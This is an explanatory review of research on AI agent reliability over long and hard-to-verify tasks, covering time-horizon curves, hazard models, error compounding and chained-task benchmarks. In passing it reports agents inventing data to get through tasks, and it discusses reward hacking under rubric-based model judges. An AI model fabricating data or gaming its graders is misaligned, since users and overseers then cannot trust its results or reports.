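# Do AI agents become less reliable on long tasks that are hard to verify? The evidence, and how the gap to human experts is measured

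## What the question means and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It takes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, uses the result to choose the next action, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. Companies now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. It is less clear how reliable the agents' work is, and reliability may vary a great deal between kinds of job.

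Two tasks that take a human expert equally long can differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, a good engineer in an AI research group might need four hours to repair a program that fails thirty of its tests, and anyone could then check the repair in a minute by running the tests. A good researcher in the same group might also need four hours to choose among six proposals when there is only enough computing power for one large experiment. That choice calls for judgement, meaning the ability to choose well when no quick or clear feedback shows which option is right. The experiment has to run first, its result may be ambiguous, and nobody learns what the five rejected proposals would have yielded because they never run. Two senior researchers may still disagree about the decision a year later.

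OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a division of work at the company along roughly this line. Agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This could be because agents are bad at making those judgments, or because the company has no quick way to find out whether they are good at it. The two explanations call for different evidence.

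### Task length

Task length means the time a skilled person would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it this way in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starting with an estimate of how long a human expert takes on each task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and typically requires hours to weeks of skilled work.

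Task length can be measured in units other than hours, and these sometimes work better. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks taken from recordings of real work, the number of commands in the human solution predicted agents' failures better than the time the human had spent. Agents' success rates were between 25.0% and 41.2% on tasks of 21 or more commands, even where the person had finished quickly, and reached as much as 70.6% on tasks of 6 to 10 commands. But the people in those recordings had planned the work beforehand, so a short recording may leave out a lot of preparation. The result is therefore evidence against using recorded time as a measure, but less clear evidence against using the time a person would need without that preparation.

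The amount of material an agent is given seems to matter less than either. In *VADE* (2026), a system that builds agent tasks out of professional material, extra documents or background made finance tasks harder only when they changed a checkable relationship in the answer.

### Verifiability

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and uncontroversially someone can establish whether a result is good. It has at least three parts, and a result can rate high on one and low on another. Checking every statement in a long essay can take more work than writing it, even though the facts are already available and careful checkers will mostly agree. A forecast that a law will pass by June takes almost no work to check and leaves little to argue about, but nobody can check it until June. Two readers can each finish a short poem in a minute and never agree on whether it is beautiful. *LLM’s Verification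 Problem* (2026), an explanatory post, excludes cases like the poem and sorts only the remaining tasks by how hard they are to check.

The 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a longer list of properties: whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is, whether a check takes seconds, whether many checks can run at once, how closely the check matches real quality, and whether it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. How closely the check matches quality deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a check can be easy to run, fast and undisputed and still measure the wrong thing. In one of the essay's examples, building a site like Instagram takes a team years, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. That is true if "works" means that the pages load, but a layperson cannot see whether the site leaks passwords. How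 verifiable a task is therefore depends on the standard of success.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing a check in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and code becomes quick to check once somebody has written thorough tests. Most benchmarks consist of tasks for which somebody has already done this work, but the resulting checks are not always sound. Researchers found errors, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later found that agents were markedly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

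How hard a task is to verify depends on who checks it and when. An agent repairing code can run the tests every few minutes and correct its mistakes. An agent making a forecast can't check its answer as it works, but a grader can easily check it once the outcome is known. This makes forecasts unusually useful for studying how reliable agents are on tasks they can't easily verify.

Length and verifiability vary independently, as the following examples show.

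| Skilled human time | Quick, cheap and undisputed to check | Slow, costly or disputed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Correcting a function that fails one test | Proposing a new diet for the general population, which would take years to assess |
| Days or more | Writing a large program for which a thorough test suite already exists | Setting a laboratory's research programme for the coming year |

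Longer tasks tend to be harder to verify, since long projects usually have vague aims and late results. Long consulting projects differ from short coding exercises in both length and difficulty of verification, so if agents succeed less often on the consulting projects, either difference or both could be the cause.

### Success rate and reliability

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the stated standard. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts, small changes to the task and long runs. An agent can have a high success rate and still be rather unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call this pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability that at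 least one attempt succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it exceeds 99.99%.

Which of these numbers matters to a user depends on how easily the user can check the work. For the repair, a manager can start eight attempts, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes, so pass@8 measures how often the manager ends up with a repair that passes. For the choice of experiment, the manager gets eight recommendations but has no test to pick out a good one, so a high pass@8 is worth very little.

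The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same success rate, but its average pass^8 is 90%, and its user can learn which tasks not to give it. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Anchor* (2026), coding agents passed 29.8% of 6,000 attempts and averaged 54.3% on pass@5. If every attempt had independently had a 29.8% chance of success, five attempts would have produced at least one success about 83% of the time. Much of the failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks or agents and persisted across repeated attempts.

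Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more broadly, using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They assessed whether an agent repeats its results, whether it copes with faults and rewordings, whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling. Each model ran each task five times. Most models handled injected technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

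The way consistency is scored should temper that last finding. The score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate, and these scores are averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, while one that always fails scores a perfect 1 because its outcomes never vary. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, though most users would consider it the better agent. Pass^k would not fall in this case.

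### The human baseline

A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same tasks the model gets, and the people who supply it are called baseliners. Without one, a low success rate is hard to interpret. Agents that pick the best of the six experiments 40% of the time would be far behind experts who manage 80% but close to experts who manage 45%.

The 2025 study *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* used a human baseline to compare agents with human workers on tasks from a range of occupations. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, partly because agents invented data to get through a task. Those agents are more than a year old, so the size of the gap has probably changed. Human baselines are scarcer for long tasks, where they would be most informative. The task suite for METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human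 times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that agents do badly on long, murky work may have any of these in mind:

1. Success falls as tasks get longer.
2. At equal length, success falls as results get harder to verify.
3. Agents fall further behind human experts as tasks get longer or harder to verify.
4. The distance between agents and experts is closing over time, or it is not.

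The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to lengthen a task while keeping its subject and scoring fixed. Task suites that measure length by how long people take give weaker evidence about this effect, because a ten-hour task usually differs from a ten-minute one in more than length.

Testing the effect of verifiability requires pairs of tasks matched for length and subject, like the repair and the choice. Researchers also need a way to verify the hard-to-verify work, or they can't tell whether agents fail at it. They can pay experts to grade it. They can also use questions whose answers are available to the researchers but not to the agent during the task, such as forecasts that can be scored later, or simulations in which the experimenter can see how every decision turns out.

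Measuring the gap to human experts requires experts to do the same tasks under the same grading, because people also get worse on long, hard-to-verify tasks. If agents drop from 80% to 40% as tasks lengthen while experts drop from 95% to 55%, the agents' success rate halves but the gap stays at 15 points. Grading errors can also shrink the measured gap. Suppose graders reach the wrong verdict on a quarter of all work, whether good or bad. An expert who truly succeeds 90% of the time will score 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), while an agent that truly succeeds half the time will still score 50%. The measured gap is then 20 points, when the real gap is 40. So a small measured gap on hard-to-verify work may partly reflect grading errors.

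To support a claim about the trend, a study must test successive generations of models on the same tasks and compare them with the same human standard. Commentary often confuses this claim with the others. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described models as lagging on judgement, which could mean lower scores, slower improvement or a wider gap with people. The same month, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts of AI progress and companies' records of what their agents do was growing. That gap could grow even while agents were catching up with human experts.

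### Why anyone expects a gap

The main reason is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a procedure gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Since training may need an enormous number of these scores, the procedure has to be one a computer can run, such as a test suite or a check against an answer key. The choice of experiment has no such procedure, and at best it gets one contested score after several months. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives this as the reason that training with checkable rewards so often centres on mathematics and code.

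Length adds a separate difficulty because an agent's three-hour attempt yields a single score, and that score does not show which of the several hundred steps helped or hurt the result.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes the rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Its evidence is that most AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, as the essay points out, so there are few results on hard-to-verify tasks to compare with.

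Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence. On three of four measures, progress sped up when "reasoning" models arrived, which developers had trained with more reinforcement learning. The trend for those models was two to three times as steep as for others. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI, a research group, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. It did not measure such work, so the finding is consistent with the rule but doesn't really test it. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of machine-learning problems that a program can also score. It showed no acceleration, though there were few early data points. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. If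 that is right, checkable results allow developers to train models on a task, but progress also depends on whether they do so.

Developers are also trying to get past the restriction. One method replaces the answer key with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and has a second language model, called a model judge, score each attempt against it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to the large majority of real tasks, where no program can establish correctness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that training then rewards whatever that particular judge scores highly against the rubric, which may not be good work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that training tolerates erroneous rewards. Both could be right, depending on whether the errors are random or consistent.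 Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a judge that always overrates confident prose will teach a model to write that way.

Skills might also carry over between tasks. A model that has learned from the repair how to plan, read carefully and catch its own mistakes may do better at the choice without any training on choices. If much of this skill carries over, the gap could be small even on tasks where nobody can compute a reward.

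## How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks, even though the steps of the longer tasks are no harder.

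Applying this to real work requires counting steps, and there is no agreed way to count them. For example, reading the error messages while repairing a program could count as one step or thirty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by using task length instead of the number of steps.

### Constant hazard

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses the hazard rate, an idea from the statistics of how long things last. For an agent it is the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. Ord assumes that this rate stays the same from the first minute of a task to the last. It then makes no difference whether someone describes the work as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time.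 That length is the 50% time horizon, T50, so the success rate on a task of length *t* is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*. Setting S(t) = *q* and solving for t gives t = T50 × log₂(1/*q*). The multiplier log₂(1/*q*) is 0.322 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. With constant hazard, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Nobody has checked the 99% figure directly. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short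 tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

When Ord proposed the formula, he judged from the plots that it matched METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He called for a proper statistical comparison. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

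### A case that fits badly

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes (289 × 0.322), and Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks rather than the 20% on METR's curve.

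Later estimates narrow the discrepancy but don't remove it. On its enlarged task suite, METR put the 50% horizon at 320 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. In a reply to Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Thomas Kwa of METR has since put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes for what he believed was the same model.

METR itself uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

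S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

METR fits β, which sets how steeply success falls, separately for each model. The 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/β), so a β of about 0.58 reproduces both of the original figures for Opus 4.5. This match is not evidence for the logistic curve, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can pass through any two such points.

Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a better argument for it. Hilton supposes that an agent fails a long task because of the task's single hardest part, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard part. Hilton models this by drawing one random number for each unit of the task's length and a fixed quantity for the agent, with more for a stronger agent. The agent succeeds if the largest number is one of its own. Since every number is equally likely to be the largest, the agent's chance of success is its share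 of the draws, which is exactly the logistic curve with β = 1.

On that curve, doubling a task's length halves the *odds* of success, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The difference from constant hazard is large on long tasks. At eight times the 50% horizon, Hilton's model gives an 11% chance of success, while constant hazard gives 0.4%. Hilton found β values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, all older than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5's β of 0.58 means its curve is unusually flat under Hilton's model too.

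### Why the curve might be so flat

One possible cause of the flat curve is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such differences can flatten the curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. It will succeed on only 80% of 27-minute tasks, because it already fails many of the difficult ones at that length. It will still succeed on 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, because it completes most of the easier ones. These invented numbers reproduce both of METR's original figures for Opus 4.5.

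Moss tried to separate the two effects by estimating how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length. Kwa read Moss's plot as showing that the latest model's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The 110 minutes is close to what constant hazard predicts. However, a statistician who works with METR suspected that Moss had overestimated the variation. Some task lengths are estimates because people have never been timed on those tasks, and Moss's model counts errors in the estimates as differences in difficulty.

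The hazard could also change as the agent works. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number κ to Ord's formula: S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ). The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He interprets this to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while agents keep making fatal errors at a higher rate.

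This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ = 0.6, the original 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, much nearer the measured value than the 93 minutes implied by a constant hazard.

But Ord had already noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks makes the hazard appear to fall. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. The original ratio for Opus 4.5 was 0.09, so Hamilton's values of κ cannot show that hazard falls within a task.

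The human figure has a similar problem, because the data combine people of different ability. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant, the success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that calculation halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.) People may recover from mistakes better than agents do, or the successes on long tasks may have come mainly from the strongest people.

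Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether differences between tasks explain the flat curve. If they do, two attempts at the same task should usually have the same outcome. Zhao reanalysed METR's records using how often repeated attempts agreed, and none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older task suite, it seemed to rise. However, Zhao's method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm.

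Noise may also account for much of the misfit. METR's original 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to about 21 hours. If the true value was 110 minutes, constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the reported 27. The interval is wide partly because the suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, as Goel points out in *How to game the METR plot*.

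The 80% figure is fragile for other reasons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had made every curve slightly too flat and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the mistake and a second distortion that remained after the correction. The logistic curve puts the chance of failure on very easy tasks at almost zero, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. To test this effect, METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success in the results of the later Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

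Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely increases from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. If a model's success rate is near 80% throughout that range, changing the rate by a few percentage points can move the model's 80% horizon by many minutes.

Of these explanations, variation in difficulty has the most direct support, since GPT-5 repeatedly solved some two-hour tasks and repeatedly failed others. The evidence that hazard falls during a task is weak. This uncertainty matters most to people who need very reliable work. For Opus 4.5, assuming constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve through METR's two original figures gives seven seconds and a Weibull curve gives less than three seconds. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and that applies to the 23 minutes calculated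 above for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

### Catching and repairing errors

So far, every error has been fatal. Real agents notice some of their mistakes and fix them. If an agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the rate of errors that remain is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) per step, and the chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right at the first try, the results are:

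| Steps | No errors repaired (*c* = 0) | Half repaired (*c* = 0.5) | Nine in ten repaired (*c* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

Repairing a fraction *c* of errors multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1/(1 − *c*). Without repairs, this agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. The horizon rises to 138 steps if it repairs half its errors and 693 if it repairs nine in ten.

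How easily an agent can verify its work affects *c*. An agent repairing a program can catch many of its mistakes by running the tests, while an agent choosing among six proposed experiments may misread an earlier result and get no signal that anything is wrong. Even if both agents make errors equally often, the second has a lower *c*, and its success rate should fall faster as the work gets longer. A check raises *c* only if the agent can use it while working, so a grader's answer key doesn't help if the agent sees it only afterwards.

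In the table, repairing nine in ten errors instead of half raises the success rate by 8 percentage points at 20 steps, 45 at 200 and 36 at 1,000. A study that uses only very short tasks, or only tasks so long that nearly every attempt fails, could easily underestimate how much checking matters.

An agent that repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task has a lower hazard than one that repairs none, but its hazard is still constant. Constant hazard therefore doesn't establish Ord's interpretation that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Hazard could fall if, for example, an agent got better at finding its mistakes as it learned the material. Because the shape of the curve doesn't show how many errors an agent repairs, estimating *c* takes experiments that follow errors step by step.

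### What would prove the calculation wrong

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that *p* is the same however long the task is. Zhao found that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task, so the formula can fail. Qwen3-8B, an open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the short-task level. A verified intermediate result may therefore help more than the formula suggests, because it lets the model treat the remaining steps as a new task as well as correcting earlier errors.

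The formula's second assumption is that one unrepaired error ruins the work. Researchers could test this by checking how many successful attempts contain mistakes that the agent never fixed. If many do, the tasks tolerate more errors than the formula assumes. Choosing an experiment may be one such task, since an agent can misjudge two weak proposals and still pick the best one. By contrast, Hilton's model raises the possibility that a task fails because one part is beyond the agent's ability. A perfect check would then reveal the failure without helping the agent fix it, so the agent would get stuck at the same point in attempt after attempt.

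The formula also assumes that correcting an error takes no extra steps. If each repair instead takes *r* extra steps, which can go wrong like any others, then with *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, the chance *s* that a step succeeds, either at first or after repairs, satisfies *s* = 0.99 + 0.009*s*^*r*. A 200-step task then succeeds with probability *s*²⁰⁰. If a repair takes 10 steps, success falls only from 82% to 80%. If it takes 100 steps, success falls to about 46%. The assumption would be wrong if agents with a good check kept running out of time or money before they finished, or did no better than agents without one on the same budget. Late feedback makes long repairs more likely, because an agent that learns after a week that its first assumption was wrong may have to redo the whole week's work.

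## Experiments that lengthen a task and keep the scoring fixed

The compounding formula *p*ⁿ assumes that a step is as likely to succeed in a long task as in a short one. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task twice, once on its own and once as part of a longer job, and grading it the same way both times. If the agent does worse in the longer job, the cause can't be different subject matter or stricter grading.

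*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) gave agents some subtasks both within long projects and on their own, under identical criteria. Agents did substantially better on the subtasks alone. The benchmark has 32 everyday projects, collected from people of varied backgrounds and run in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages depend on decisions, figures and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. Automatic checks of the final state and rubric-based graders score each project on an average of 195 criteria. The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal supporting software and 38.5% with a widely used harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). No model completed a whole project.

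The comparison between subtasks inside and outside a project is more informative than the fact that no project was finished. If its failures were independent, an agent that met each of 195 criteria 99% of the time would meet all of them in only 14% of projects. Requiring an agent to meet every criterion therefore gives low scores on long projects even when the agent works no worse than it would on a short one.

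The same arithmetic applies to a test from Replit, a company whose customers build software by instructing an agent. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had nine models build 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests, and counted a build as successful only if it passed all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The 544 test plans averaged 32 per product, and a model with an independent 98% chance of passing each plan would pass all 32 only 52% of the time (0.98³²). Strict scoring alone could therefore account for the drop from 98% to 65%.

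Strict scoring can't explain Chua's result, because the criteria for each subtask stayed the same. At least two other explanations are possible. An agent may work less well in the middle of a long job, for example because it loses track of a long history. Or it may work just as well but start from wrong figures and faulty files it produced earlier.

### The same request alone and in a chain

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) separated these explanations using programming work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request came with tests, hidden from the agent, that the project's developers had written at the time. A model wrote the instructions from those tests, and the researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own code passed every test in it.

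The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code as it had left it after the previous request. Nobody told it whether its earlier work had passed or that the request belonged to a chain.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time. When requests came in chains, the models completed between 66% and 84% of them, with an average of about 74%. At the end of a chain, the code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts.

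Every request started a fresh conversation, so the agents can't have lost track of a long history or copied errors from their own transcripts. The damage must have come through the code. To confirm this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same later request with different starting code. When the agents' own code had passed all its tests, every model did almost as well on it as on the developers' code, within 4 percentage points. When the code contained a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the agents failed about twice as often.

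The effect grew as mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, 92.2% after one failure, 86.0% after two and 61.1% after three or more. Chains with several failures are probably harder, which would exaggerate this trend. But agents also failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when they started from the developers' code, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

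The chains also give some evidence about the hazard rate. An agent with no failures so far had about a 3% to 6% chance of failing the next request, depending on the model, and this chance didn't fall as the chain went on. At 5% per request, an agent would get through 20 requests without a failure 36% of the time, close to the measured average of 39%. The hazard of a first failure was therefore roughly constant from request to request, which fits Ord's original hypothesis better than his later one.

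Agents missed their mistakes mainly because they submitted work once their own tests passed, and those tests often missed the same problem. Reviewing the code didn't help much. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Agents completed more chains when, after each failed request, the researchers told them only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. However, the share of chains in which an attempt broke something that had worked before also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test.

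The set-up may overstate the problem because the agents don't know they are part of a chain, so they have little reason to look for faults in the code they receive. A company could tell its agents to check for faults.

Chaining tasks also lowers newer models' scores less. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of chains, Opus 5 completed 62% and Opus 5.5 completed 67%. Catasta found a faster rise at Replit, where the share of builds that fully worked rose from 3% to 53% over three successive releases of one model family. Neither result includes people, so they show that agents are improving on long tasks but not whether agents are catching up with experts.

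### Artificial tasks with more steps

Artificial tasks allow tighter control, because a researcher can add steps without changing anything else. In one task from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), the agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next, and only the number of hops changes. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded at two and four hops, but only 20% of the time at eight and 7% at sixteen. Apart from one much smaller model, DeepSeek-V3 did best of the nine models at sixteen hops, where it succeeded 27% of the time, down from 100% at four.

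These numbers are rough. The published success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per figure, so one more success would raise a rate by nearly 7 percentage points. Most of the models date from 2024, and some of their failures came from writing a command in the wrong format. In 21% of all runs, the program that carried out the agent's commands could not read at least one of the agent's outputs.

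Mittal concludes that success usually follows the compounding formula, and gives an average single-step reliability of 0.61. The paper then projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. Those projections can't come from putting 0.61 into the formula, since 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Mittal most likely made a separate projection for each combination of model and task and then averaged them. If half the combinations had a per-step reliability of 0.99 and the other half 0.23, the average reliability would be 0.61, but average success would be 46% at 8 steps and 18% at 100, because the reliable half would still succeed fairly often. If Mittal did average this way, 0.61 doesn't describe any particular agent on any particular task. The 42% depends on which models and tasks Mittal happened to include,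 and it is a poor guide to what to expect from a current agent. The 100-step figure is also extrapolated far beyond the longest tasks in the study, which had 32 steps.

The formula fit the results better than two alternatives, a sudden drop and a straight line, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight hops and only 13% at sixteen, where constant reliability implies 76%. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Part of that fall comes from earlier errors, because an agent that gets an account balance wrong early on will report wrong balances later even if it makes no new mistake.

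In a more useful part of the study, Mittal tested whether long histories cause the decline by running three of the tasks with the full history and again with a shortened one, keeping the number of operations the same. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened one. Mittal infers that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the amount of text. However, shortening the history may also remove information that the agent needs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text length. The fresh conversations in Cuadron and Gupta's chains are better evidence that agents can fail on long work without a long history.

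Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, extended the approach to more realistic settings, namely websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Buying headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions, even if a particular agent takes more. They lengthened database and operating system tasks by adding necessary steps, such as extra permission checks. For websites and robots, they joined several separate tasks into one, which lowers the success rate even if the combination adds no difficulty, because the agent has to succeed at every part.

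In more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, agents failed more often on longer tasks, but the length at which they broke down varied widely between settings. A robot that reliably moves one coloured cube may fail completely when the task requires three steps in sequence, while agents on websites handle three steps easily. There is therefore probably no single length at which a task becomes too long for agents.

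Wang and colleagues also found that bad plans and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of failures in longer tasks. A model sorted the failures into types, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on the 40 runs that both had labelled. Some of this increase would happen with any agent, because a very short task contains almost nothing to forget.

### Tasks that are long for people but short for agents

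Agents don't always do worse on tasks that take people longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, and gave partial credit for completed parts. The table shows the average scores.

| Kind of task | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
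|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the larger study, software scores fell by half while document scores hardly moved. The contrast was greater in an earlier trial, where software scores fell from 0.97 on the shortest tasks to 0.25 on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, while document scores were 0.81 on both. But the earlier trial is weaker evidence, because it had only 19 tasks across all twelve combinations of subject and length, and its software score went back up to 0.68 on the longest tasks.

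One reason for the difference is that tasks that take a person equally long can take an agent different numbers of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, because a model can read several files at once. Software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25 actions. This supports measuring length in steps when studying how errors build up, as the results from *TerminalWorld* also suggested.

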